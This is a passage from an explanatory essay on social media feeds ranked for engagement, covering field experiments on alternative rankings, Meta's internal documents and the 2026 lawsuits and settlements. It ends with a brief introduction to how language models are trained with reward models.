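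Affective polarisation stayed the same even among people who had just switched ranking on, so the effect on following can't explain the lack of change. Either feeds have little influence on how people feel about their opponents, or switching between whole feeds changes too many things at once for the influence to show. To find out which, researchers have to change one kind of content and keep the rest the same.

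### Moving hostile posts up or down

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran an experiment on X, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). Their browser extension intercepted each participant's ranked feed and sent the political posts to a language model. The model checked each post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the experiment changed their feeds.

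The researchers ran two experiments side by side, with 1,256 people in total. After three days of normal use, the extension altered the feeds of the treated groups for a week. In one experiment, it pushed all hostile posts far down the feed, so that people saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, so that people saw 23% more. Afterwards, everyone rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100.

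| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Anger, reported while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness, reported while scrolling (0 to 100) | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

The two experiments moved people in opposite directions by similar amounts, which makes the result more convincing than either experiment alone. But each estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. By the end of the experiment, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on emotions.

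Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem that a platform could move hostile posts down without losing engagement. When the extension moved them down, the repost rate was 0.46%, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and the like rate was 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. When it added hostile posts, both rates were higher than in the control group. With so few people, these differences could be chance, but they are all consistent with hostility raising engagement. A platform with hundreds of millions of users would want a larger test before relying on the result.

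In the same collaboration with Meta that tested chronological feeds, researchers reduced how much people saw from politically like-minded sources in one experiment and reduced reshared posts in another. Neither change affected political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, which features an interview with Guess. Showing people fewer posts from their own side doesn't make the other side's posts less hostile, and how posts describe opponents seems to matter more.

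### Five new rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested new objectives in a field experiment with 9,386 people, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They held a competition for alternative ranking methods, had a panel of academics judge the entries, and tested three of them along with two methods of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied these methods to participants' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on desktop computers.

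Whenever a participant opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder them, remove some or add new ones. The control group's posts went through the same server but came back unchanged. This took half a second for every feed, so participants couldn't guess their group from the delay.

| Ranking method | What it did | Change in affective polarisation |
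|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy expectations, such as a liberal group backing a conservative position | Not significant |
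| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts on topics of interest to the user from 95 credible news sources with varied politics | −0.044 standard deviations |

Several of these methods promote *bridging content*, meaning posts that people on opposing sides are likely to value. Suppose that 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans would value post A, and that 45% of each party would value post B. If the parties are the same size, ranking by popularity puts A first, with 50% against 45%. A bridging method might instead score each post by its support in the party that values it less, which puts B first, with 45% against 10%. Diverse Approval applied this idea fairly directly, using a language model to judge what each party would think of a post. The two Uprank methods used only a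 post's tone and style, on the theory that people across the divide respond well to compassion and reasoning.

Before the experiment began, the researchers committed to judging the five methods together. On average, the methods reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, this moves a person in the middle of the range past about one person in a hundred. Measured as the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, the reduction was 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over the last four decades, so the reduction amounts to two and a half years of growth.

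They also compare it with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that figure is only the increase in warmth towards the other party. The 1.5 points also include a decrease in warmth towards people's own party, so people warmed to the other party by less than 1.5 points.

Participants spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit than they otherwise would have, but 19 seconds more on X. The paper's subtitle describes less polarisation "without sacrificing engagement", which is true of X but not quite of the other two. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own account of the results, says they don't know why X differed. The increase suggests that X had not already found the ranking that keeps people on the site longest. However, Diverse Approval, the most direct attempt at bridging,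 significantly reduced time on X.

People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by an average of 0.038 standard deviations on an index of four questions. By this measure, the harm to users' experience was at least as large as the improvement in polarisation. Most of the harm came from two methods, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news upsets people and that posts contradicting their expectations can be unpleasant. Both methods also added posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow, perhaps in place of posts they liked. The method that raised bridging posts and lowered toxic ones did not significantly worsen people's experience, which arguably makes it the best of the five.

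The experiment had ten main outcomes, and most of them did not change. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, or beliefs about how far the other party supports it. People did not know more about the news, even after the extension had added news to their feeds for months. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. With ten outcomes, one or two apparent effects could be due to chance. The polarisation result meets only the usual 5% standard of significance, but all five methods moved polarisation in the same direction, so chance is a less likely explanation.

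The bridging methods relied on proxies, some of which failed before the experiment began. The researchers dropped a nuance detector because it responded mostly to the length of a comment, so using it would have meant ranking long comments above short ones. They also dropped a profanity detector because it flagged too many constructive posts.

### Three feeds compared on Bluesky

All the experiments on ranked feeds described so far began with posts that a platform had already chosen, largely for engagement, so that objective still influenced which posts were available when researchers added a new one. On Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, William Brady and colleagues could write all the ranking software. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes their experiment, which *Nature* published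 in 2026.

For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans each used one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement to imitate the large platforms, and another was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", ranked posts by people who post extremely often lower, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

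This design compares two feeds that software ranked for different objectives, a comparison the chronological experiments lacked. The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and by nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. The diversified feed showed people less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed did, so the extra outrage came from the engagement objective, not from ranking itself. It is less clear whether the diversified feed did better than a chronological one, because Northwestern's account compares it mainly with the engagement feed.

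People who used the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, whereas the researchers had predicted a different misjudgment. People on the diversified feed judged this more accurately and, after the election, enjoyed Bluesky more than people on the engagement feed did. The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared.

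A bridging feed can also distort people's impressions. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies on a simulated platform with 7,295 participants. Ranking by engagement led people to overestimate how common moralising, emotional posts in favour of one's own side were. A bridging method reduced such posts but led people to underestimate how common some of them were. Someone who knows the other party only through its most agreeable posts may be surprised by an election result.

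Brady and colleagues mention that Bluesky's users lean left and that two months is a short time. They also built their own imitation of an engagement feed, and X or Facebook may rank posts quite differently.

### Ranking by the values users choose

In the experiments above, researchers decided what the feeds should promote. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let users decide. They used the same list of 19 values that Epstein and colleagues used to study X's feed. A language model estimates how strongly each post expresses each value, and the user says how much each value should count. The score of a post p for a user u is then

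score(u, p) = Σ wᵥ(u) × xᵥ(p)

where xᵥ(p) is how strongly the post expresses value v, and wᵥ(u) is the weight the user gives it. The weight is negative for values the user wants to see less of. This is the same kind of weighted sum that X uses, except that values take the place of predicted actions and users set the weights instead of engineers.

For example, a user might give caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5. A post about volunteering that scores 0.8 for caring and 0.2 for achievement gets 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A boast about a promotion that scores 0.1 for caring and 0.9 for achievement gets 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.35, so it ranks lower however many people like it.

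In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, the researchers re-ranked participants' own X feeds in this way and asked them to pick out the re-ranked feed. People could tell the two apart, although it became harder as they adjusted more values at once. The researchers compared the new order with X's using Kendall's tau, which is the share of post pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.06, so the two rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs, compared with 50% for a random order.

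These experiments show that a feed can recognisably follow people's instructions. They did not test whether people were happier with such a feed after a month or would keep using it. The method could also only reorder the posts that X had already offered, so the feed still depended on X's selection.

Feeds can also rank posts by what users say they want. In Milli and colleagues' Twitter data, this reduced hostility but risked creating echo chambers. A large live test would be more informative. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a plan by Meta employees and outside researchers to run one on Facebook, changing the ranking for volunteers so that it responded to their feedback for several months. The article does not report any results.

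### Whether large gains need cost much engagement

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) describes a mathematical model in which users gain a great deal while the platform loses almost no engagement. If this were true of real platforms, persuading them to change would be much easier.

On each visit, a platform shows a user two posts. The user picks the more appealing one or does something else instead. Popular posts have an average value of 1 to everyone. Niche posts are worth a great deal to a small share p of users, whom we can call fans, and −1 to everyone else. Fans value them at (1 − p)/p, which makes the average across all users exactly zero. Doing something else is also worth zero on average. If the two posts have average values a and b for a user, then

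chance of picking a post = (eᵃ + eᵇ) / (1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

expected benefit = ln(1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

Suppose one user in a hundred is a fan, so fans value niche posts at 99. The formulas give these results for a single visit.

| | Two popular posts | One popular, one niche |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a fan picks a post | 84.5% | Almost 100% |
| Chance that anyone else does | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| Average engagement | 84.5% | 75.8% |
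| Benefit to a fan | 1.86 | 99 |
| Benefit to anyone else | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Average benefit | 1.86 | 2.38 |

A platform that optimises for engagement on a single visit shows two popular posts. Showing the niche post raises the average benefit by more than a quarter but lowers engagement, because engagement counts every pick equally, whether the post is worth 1 or 99 to the person who picked it.

The platform can do much better over many visits by learning who the fans are. It shows everyone one post of each kind and stops showing niche posts to a user who passes them over. Users who aren't fans pass over a niche post 91% of the time, so their test lasts only 1.1 visits on average. Fans keep getting niche posts because they keep picking them. Engagement falls only slightly and temporarily, while fans continue to benefit.

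How small the loss looks depends on how far ahead the platform plans. Besbes and colleagues weight each visit δ times as much as the one before. A δ of 0 means that only the present visit counts, and a δ of 0.99 means, roughly, that the platform looks a hundred visits ahead. They compare the learning method with showing only popular posts, and their results are for the case where fans are extremely rare.

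| δ | Change in engagement | Change in average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The gain of more than 50% is an average, so it doesn't show who benefits. In the example with one fan in a hundred, that one person gets the whole gain, and the other ninety-nine lose slightly during the test. The test could still be worthwhile, since people who discover a lasting passion may gain a lot, but the average gain doesn't mean that most users are poorly served by their feeds.

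The conflict between engagement and benefit also holds in fewer cases than it seems to. In the same example, fans engage more once they start getting niche posts, so the engagement gained eventually makes up for what the test lost. By the model's formulas, this takes about sixty visits, which an active social media user might make in a few weeks. A platform that cared only about long-term engagement would therefore run the test anyway. For the conflict to persist, fans have to be rarer still, and in the model rarer fans are even keener. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations in which the platform did not know these values in advance, and found a similar pattern when the benefits of niche posts went to a small share of users.

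The field experiments support only half of the prediction. New objectives usually reduced engagement only slightly, and on X they increased the time people spent, but the large gains did not appear. Stray and colleagues found no change in well-being and slightly worse experiences, and the greater enjoyment on Bluesky appeared only after the election. These results don't refute the model, because the experiments changed the political tone of feeds and none tested the model's recommendation, which is to find out what each person unexpectedly loves. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes did introduce unfamiliar posts, but didn't stop when a user showed no interest. In a fair trial of the model, researchers would stop showing unfamiliar posts to people who ignored them, then ask the remaining users how much they valued what they had found.

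### Why a real platform might see different effects

The effects in these experiments are small, but Stray and colleagues expect them to be larger if a platform adopted the new rankings for everyone. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. People who become less hostile may also share fewer hostile posts, which would improve their friends' feeds. Journalists, politicians and other creators would also have a reason to write the sort of post that the new rankings promote.

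The first reason is convincing, but creators' responses could help or hurt. In the experiments, nobody tailored posts to the new rankings, because almost nobody's audience was using them. On a real platform, creators would look for whatever the software misclassifies as compassion or reasoning, much as they learned to write clickbait. If the faulty nuance detector had been part of X's ranking, people would soon have found that padding a comment made it more visible.

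The participants were also unusual. Stray and colleagues recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a desktop computer and were willing to install an extension that could read their feeds. Of the 17,095 who installed it, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed at least one survey, and 3,739 answered the final survey. People dropped out at similar rates whichever ranking they had, so dropout probably did not cause the differences between groups, but those who stayed may respond differently from most users. About 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. Someone who uses Facebook for family photographs would probably notice little change.

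The experiments covered an American election campaign, when feeds contain more political hostility than usual and people's loyalties may be harder to shift. Six months is long for this kind of research, and Stray and colleagues think it is long enough for users to get used to a new ranking. One-off interventions, such as a conversation or a quiz, reduce the gap in warmth between the parties by an average of 5.4 points, several times as much as the ranking changes did, but the effect wears off. A change in ranking can stay in place indefinitely, though nobody has yet shown that its effect lasts for years.

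### Who decides what replaces engagement

Every alternative to engagement involves a judgement about what people should see. Piccardi and colleagues counted opposition to cooperation between the parties as one of their eight harmful attitudes. A voter may have good reasons to reject a particular compromise, and requiring a post to show at least four of the attitudes only partly protects such a voter. Add News relied on experts to decide which news sources were credible. Even a method that promotes what both parties like is biased towards topics on which they already agree, and some important complaints are unpopular with one side at first.

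Affective polarisation may itself be a proxy, since most people who worry about it fear that it leads to violence or weakens democracy. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence that it does. In their own experiment, polarisation fell while support for political violence did not change. Part of the fall came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which many of them might not consider an improvement. Stray and colleagues say they want to make political conflict constructive, not to eliminate it, but their main measure can't distinguish a person who has learned to argue fairly from one who has stopped caring.

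A chronological feed gives the most space to whoever posts most often, and in the Meta experiment it increased the amount of untrustworthy content people saw. Companies that choose it are still deciding what people see, though the rule is simpler and easier to explain.

When users set their own ranking, their choices also affect other people, because someone who asks for more hostility may pass it on. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also warn that a platform or government could use the same method to impose its values on everyone. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, open software that will let people on Bluesky and related networks choose or create their own feeds. It could show how people respond to these rankings when they can leave at any time, although the people who choose a less hostile feed may be the ones who needed it least.

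## Whether the wrong objective is an error or a business choice

In experiments, ranking for something other than engagement often did platforms little harm, yet the large platforms still rank mainly by engagement. One explanation is that the designers want to serve users but have mistakenly chosen a poor measure of what serves them. Another is a conflict of interest, in which the feed brings in revenue, as its owner intends, and only the users are poorly served.

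A company that optimises the wrong objective by mistake needs better measurements, and will probably welcome them. But if it does so because of a conflict of interest, it may already have the measurements, and will change its feed only if its incentives or the law change.

### Telling an error from a conflict of interest

Suppose a platform can run any of three feeds, with these made-up yearly results per user.

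| Feed | Company's profit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| As it is now | £10 | £4 |
| With less clickbait | £11 | £6 |
| With less clickbait and no alerts at night | £9 | £12 |

A company that keeps the feed as it is now is making a mistake by its own standards, because cutting clickbait would earn it another £1. Once it had measured this, it would make the change whether or not it cared about users. Stopping the alerts as well would cost it £2 and give the user another £6. If the company values each pound of benefit to users as much as λ pounds of profit, it will stop the alerts only if

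9 + 12λ > 11 + 6λ

which means λ has to be more than a third. Another survey of tired users won't persuade a company with a smaller λ. In principle, a user could pay £3 for quiet nights and leave both sides better off, but free services seldom sell anything of the kind. Otherwise somebody has to change the company's figures, for example by charging it more than £2 for each user it wakes.

Changes that help both users and the company don't show whether it chose the wrong objective by mistake or for profit. YouTube's move from clicks to watch time and Facebook's demotion of clickbait both brought people back more often, so a company would have made them in either case. Stronger evidence comes from how a company responds when its staff find a harm that it would lose money by removing. Even then, one refusal to act proves little, since the staff may have been wrong or the executives may never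 have read the finding.

### What Meta's staff knew

Lawsuits have made some evidence of this kind public. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from the state's case against Meta, quote many of the company's internal documents. According to witnesses, Meta knew by 2018 that autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications were "addictive-like". A diagram in a 2020 presentation had an arrow from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" and another from there to "Less Time Spent". In 2022 staff reported that 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week behaved in ways associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it at hours when most people would be losing sleep. A June 2023 presentation stated that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms".

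This record is hard to explain as an honest error, since people at the company knew about a harm and knew that reducing it would probably reduce time spent. But the extracts don't show what executives decided as a result.

There are also signs that Meta measured results poorly, which can be true even if its objective was also a business choice. Narayanan, who testified as an expert on social media algorithms, found that Meta commonly relied on very short experiments instead of measuring value over the long run. Short tests can miss users who gradually leave, so this practice may have cost the company money too.

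At Meta's trial in New Mexico, neither side's lawyers called the objective a mistake. In WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026), the state's lawyer, Linda Singer, says the output "is meant to be engagement and time spent for kids" and calls this Meta's choice. Meta's lawyer, Kevin Huff, told jurors that the company invests in safety both because it is right and because it is "good for business". He may be correct, but business reasons justify spending on safety only to the extent that the spending pays for itself.

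### How advertising rewards time

A social media company usually charges its users nothing and sells their attention to advertisers. Its daily income from one user is roughly

minutes spent × adverts per minute × price per advert

If a user spends 50 minutes a day on a service and sees one advert a minute, and each advert earns the company half a cent (all made-up figures), the company earns 25 cents a day from that user, or about $91 a year. Five more minutes a day would add about $9 a year at almost no extra cost. The advertiser pays the same whether the user enjoyed those minutes or meant to be asleep, and the difference affects the company's income only if the user later leaves.

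Newsday (2026) puts Meta's revenue for 2025 at $201 billion. If revenue were proportional to the time users spend, a 1% drop in that time would cost the company about $2 billion a year, so an executive can see an effect as large even when researchers call it small.

Competition makes it harder for a platform to give up any of that time. Teenagers have plenty of alternatives. In a 2024 Pew study that the New Mexico court cites, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily, 57% used TikTok and 50% used Instagram. Suppose two platforms each get 50 minutes a day from a teenager. A platform that drops its most compelling features loses 10 of those minutes, 5 to its rival and 5 to sleep or homework. Its better reputation and fewer lawsuits are worth as much to it as 7 minutes of adverts. The table shows one platform's result, in minutes or their equivalent.

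| | Rival keeps the features | Rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Platform keeps the features | 50 | 55 |
| Platform drops them | 47 | 52 |

Whatever the rival does, the platform gains 3 minutes by keeping the features, and the rival faces the same choice. Both therefore keep them and get 50 minutes, although each would get 52 if both dropped them. A rule requiring both to drop the features would benefit the companies as well as their users.

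The argument depends on the size of the loss. If dropping the features lost a platform 5 minutes instead of 10, either platform would gain by going first. Most losses in the ranking experiments were only seconds a day, so competition may be a better excuse for avoiding time limits than for keeping engagement ranking.

Meta itself has made this argument about competition. When it agreed to settle with a large group of states in August 2026, its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same terms, saying that "teens move fluidly across dozens of apps" (MLex, 2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026), Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion, and another $5 billion if other major companies adopt comparable protections. So Meta is urging its rivals to do something that would cost Meta $5 billion. That would make sense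 if being the only company with limits cost it more, though the appeal may also just be good publicity.

### Users who would prefer no platform at all

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) argues that staying with a popular product is weaker evidence of benefit than it seems, because the product can also harm people who don't use it. One example, from the paper's earlier version, is the social exclusion that can come from being inactive on social media. This argument weakens a possible defence of the business choice, that users who dislike the bargain are free to leave.

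Consider a student who puts these made-up values on a month of an app.

| | Her friends use it | Nobody uses it |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | £20 | – |
| She doesn't | −£30 | £35 |

Economists usually measure the app's value to her by assuming her friends keep using it. Quitting alone would take her from £20 to −£30, so she would need at least £50 to quit, and the app appears to benefit her greatly. But if the app vanished for everyone, she would go from £20 to £35. She would pay up to £15 for that, even though she opens the app every day.

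Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with college students who used TikTok or Instagram, giving them financial incentives to answer truthfully. By the usual measure, both platforms benefited the students. When the researchers accounted for the harm to people who don't use the platforms, the estimated benefit became negative. They also report that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

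This finding doesn't fit neatly under either explanation. A company could correctly measure how much each user wants to keep an account, and sincerely try to serve that wish, without discovering that many users would rather nobody had one. One user can't solve the problem by leaving, and a better ranking might not help much, since non-users could feel just as left out if Instagram were chronological. College students probably lose more than most people by missing what their friends are doing, so the result may not hold for a retired person who uses Facebook to follow a gardening group.

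### The practitioners' case

In *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023) reject the assumption that platforms simply maximise engagement to make money. Several of them work on Instagram's policies, so they have inside knowledge but also an interest in the answer. They argue that a company has to keep its platform healthy if it wants to last, and that its ranking reflects this.

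Their best evidence is that platforms do things that would make little sense if only engagement mattered. Instagram won't recommend some sensationalist or misleading posts, however much engagement they attract. Facebook and YouTube take users' survey answers into account. Instagram's ranking also varies within the app, favouring close friends in Stories, while in Reels, where most videos come from strangers, it relies partly on surveys about what people find entertaining.

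They also point out that ranking solved a real problem. Before Instagram introduced it, people missed 70% of posts in their feeds, including almost half of those from close connections. A critic who wants to abolish ranking has to explain how people would find those posts.

Arcamona and colleagues are right that "platforms maximise engagement" is too simple, but the conflict of interest could still be large. Even a company that cared only about long-run profit would run surveys and refuse to recommend posts that drive people or advertisers away. Arcamona and colleagues say that Instagram's goal is to create value for users, not to keep them on the platform for as long as possible, but a Meta note about teenagers, from three months before their article, suggests that engagement still mattered a great deal in practice.

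One of their arguments confuses a model's inputs with its objective. They say ranking by topic and quality doesn't prioritise engagement, because it analyses the post instead of users' interactions with it. But a model can use a post's content to predict how long somebody will watch.

### Verdicts, orders and findings

Courts and regulators have mostly considered harm to children, and none of their main decisions of 2026 was final when they announced it.

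| Date in 2026 | Who decided | Decision | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico jury | Meta broke state consumer law 75,000 times; $375 million | Meta said it would appeal |
| 25 March | Los Angeles jury | Meta and Google harmed one young user; $6 million | Both said they would appeal |
| July | European Commission | The design of Facebook and Instagram breaches EU law | Regulator's finding |
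| 5 August | Federal judge, California | SB 976, a law on feeds for minors, can stand for now | Preliminary ruling |
| 6 August | New Mexico judge | Meta's platforms are a public nuisance; $567 million and new safeguards | Meta said it would appeal |
| 26 August | Meta and 51 attorneys general | Settlement of up to about $17 billion | Awaiting court approval |

The Los Angeles verdict bears most directly on motive. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) calls it the first time a jury has treated social media apps as defective products. The jury ordered Meta to pay 70% of the damages and Google, which owns YouTube, to pay the rest. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026), the jurors also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which would rule out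 an innocent mistake in choosing the measure. The case concerned one woman, who began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and another jury might decide differently about another user.

The New Mexico jury dealt mainly with what Meta had told the public about its risks. The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, then considered whether the platforms were a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public. He found that Meta had designed features to optimise engagement and that these harmed teenagers. He also accepted Narayanan's evidence that the same methods could instead optimise for things such as educational goals or what users say they value.

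Yet he ordered no change to the ranking algorithms. He called the state's requests vague and compared them to putting a polluting factory into receivership. He thought they would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, the American law that generally shields websites from liability for users' posts. He also declined to restrict autoplay and infinite scroll, partly because Meta's competitors would have kept them. Instead, he ordered Meta to stop most notifications to minors at night and during school hours, hide "like" counts from them by default, and limit them to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram. KANW (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, praised the judgment but complained that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do. The order covers only New Mexico, and PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new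 child safeguards for Meta* (2026) notes that Meta had no deadline for introducing the safeguards.

The settlement would reach much further. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for under-18s, which only a parent could lift, and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the limit would fall to one hour and the block would grow to nine hours. Minors could also choose a feed without personalisation, but this would remove the engagement objective only for those who chose it. In the experiment on X, switching off ranking did little to undo the effects it had already had.

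Meta would pay the guaranteed $12.1 billion over ten years, or about 0.6% of its 2025 revenue each year. More importantly, a fixed payment doesn't change what the company earns from each additional minute of scrolling. The limits would change that, and the prospect of further damages might too. EPIC, a privacy group, says thousands of similar suits by individuals and school districts continue.

*EU Says Facebook And Instagram's 'Addictive' Design Is Illegal* (Moon, 2026) reports the European Commission's view that the two platforms violate the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In February 2026, the Commission announced preliminary findings against TikTok over similar features. Under the Act, a company can respond to preliminary findings, and the Commission can fine it for a breach only after formally deciding that it has not complied. The case against Facebook and Instagram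 may therefore still be open, even though the headline calls their design illegal.

### Whether a ranking is speech

Stanciuc (2026), in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*, explains that SB 976 requires platforms to get a parent's verifiable consent before showing a minor a feed based on past behaviour. Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that choosing what to show is protected speech. Judge Edward Davila thought they were unlikely to win and refused to suspend the contested provisions while the case continues.

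Davila distinguished moderation from personalisation. A company that bans posts about self-harm is making a value judgement, which the ban can express, but it isn't saying anything about cats when it shows someone cat videos because a model predicts that they will watch. He called such a feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests.

The mirror is a poor description of how feeds work. Engineers choose the weights, and Twitter's users said they didn't want the political tweets that its ranking picked for them. His distinction could still hold, because a distorted mirror isn't a message either. But then, oddly, a platform that promoted compassion or bridging content might get more protection for its ranking than an engagement feed would, because it would be making a value judgement. Companies would then have a reason to add some values to their formula, perhaps only for show.

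Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), objects to any attempt to separate design from content. He imagines an Instagram with the same endless scroll and recommendations, on which every video shows paint drying. He argues that nobody would get hooked, so the harm must come from what users post, and Section 230 should apply. The example shows that a feed needs interesting content to do harm, but it doesn't show that design adds nothing to the harm. In the Bluesky experiment, the amount of outrage people saw changed considerably when the ranking changed.

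Masnick's legal worry is stronger. Every forum has to put posts in some order, even if it is newest first, and a small site could not afford to defend that choice in court. A law like SB 976, which names a particular kind of feed, partly avoids this problem, but general rules on defective products or public nuisance leave each site to guess what a jury will think. Biedscheid ruled a day after Davila and was much more cautious about free speech, so higher courts will probably have to settle how far a government can regulate ranking.

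### Causation and personal responsibility

The evidence that Meta's platforms harm teenagers is stronger than the evidence that engagement ranking does. In New Mexico, the expert Zachary Ward used a 2023 state survey and the medical literature to estimate that one in ten children aged 11 to 17, or 21% of those with at least one mental health problem, would not have had a problem without social media. He adjusted for other causes that the survey recorded, but could not adjust for those it left out. Unhappy teenagers may also turn to their phones more. Another expert, Jean Twenge, relied partly on experiments, which are better evidence of cause and effect. In these, people who cut down on social media became less lonely and depressed.

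Three of Meta's experts testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together. His standard might also have been easier to meet than a scientist's, because a legal cause doesn't have to be the only explanation for a harm. But even if Ward's estimates are right, they concern social media as a whole, including bullying, messages from strangers and lost sleep. The field experiments that changed only the ranking found no effect on well-being, though they didn't study teenagers. A court could fairly hold Meta responsible for harm without anyone knowing how much of it a different objective would prevent.

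Companies also point to other people's responsibility. In Los Angeles, the defence blamed the plaintiff's troubles on alleged abuse by her parents, according to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026). Adults can delete an app, and parents can take away a phone. This is a reasonable objection to strict rules for adults, but a weaker one for children, who are worse at stopping, as Meta's own staff noted in a presentation on the teenage brain. Parents who act alone may also leave their child as the only one in the class without the app, a trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe. Biedscheid agreed that parents and teachers share the job of protecting children, but found that Meta had made it harder by not telling them enough about the risks.

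### Whether officials would choose a better objective

Regulators need proxies too, and theirs can be worse. A limit on hours treats an evening spent talking to a cousin the same as one spent scrolling compulsively. The settlement would require Meta to respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, and the quickest way to meet that target is to give each report less thought. Officials may also have aims of their own, such as hiding criticism of the government.

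The New Mexico case shows how hard it is to write a better objective into a court order. Biedscheid rejected the state's requests about algorithms partly because they were not "objective and measurable". A court can enforce a numerical target, but the target is likely to miss part of what people want. An inspector could not check compliance with an instruction broad enough to cover everything, such as to serve young users well.

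Officials can avoid some of this difficulty by making companies reveal what their rankings do instead of telling them what to rank for. Biedscheid ordered Meta to keep its data library open to researchers and let university review boards, rather than Meta, decide who may use it. Outside research could correct honest errors and make it harder for a company to claim ignorance of a harm, but it would not make the harm less profitable.

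## Language models trained for approval, sales or engagement

A language model writes its own text, whereas a social media feed selects from posts that people have already written. An objective that differs slightly from what people want can therefore affect every sentence the model produces. Developers train the model on this objective after it has learned to write.

### How a language model gets its objective

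A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a large collection of text. It learns a great deal about language and the world this way, but it is not being trained to help anyone. A model with only this training might respond to a question with five more questions, because questions often appear in lists.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company's engineers next train the model to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. Then they use reinforcement learning, scoring answers the model writes itself and adjusting it to make high-scoring answers more likely.

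The scores often come from a *reward model*, a second model trained on human judgements. People read two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. If it gives answers A and B the scores a and b, then in the usual formula

chance that a reader prefers A = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 means about 73%.

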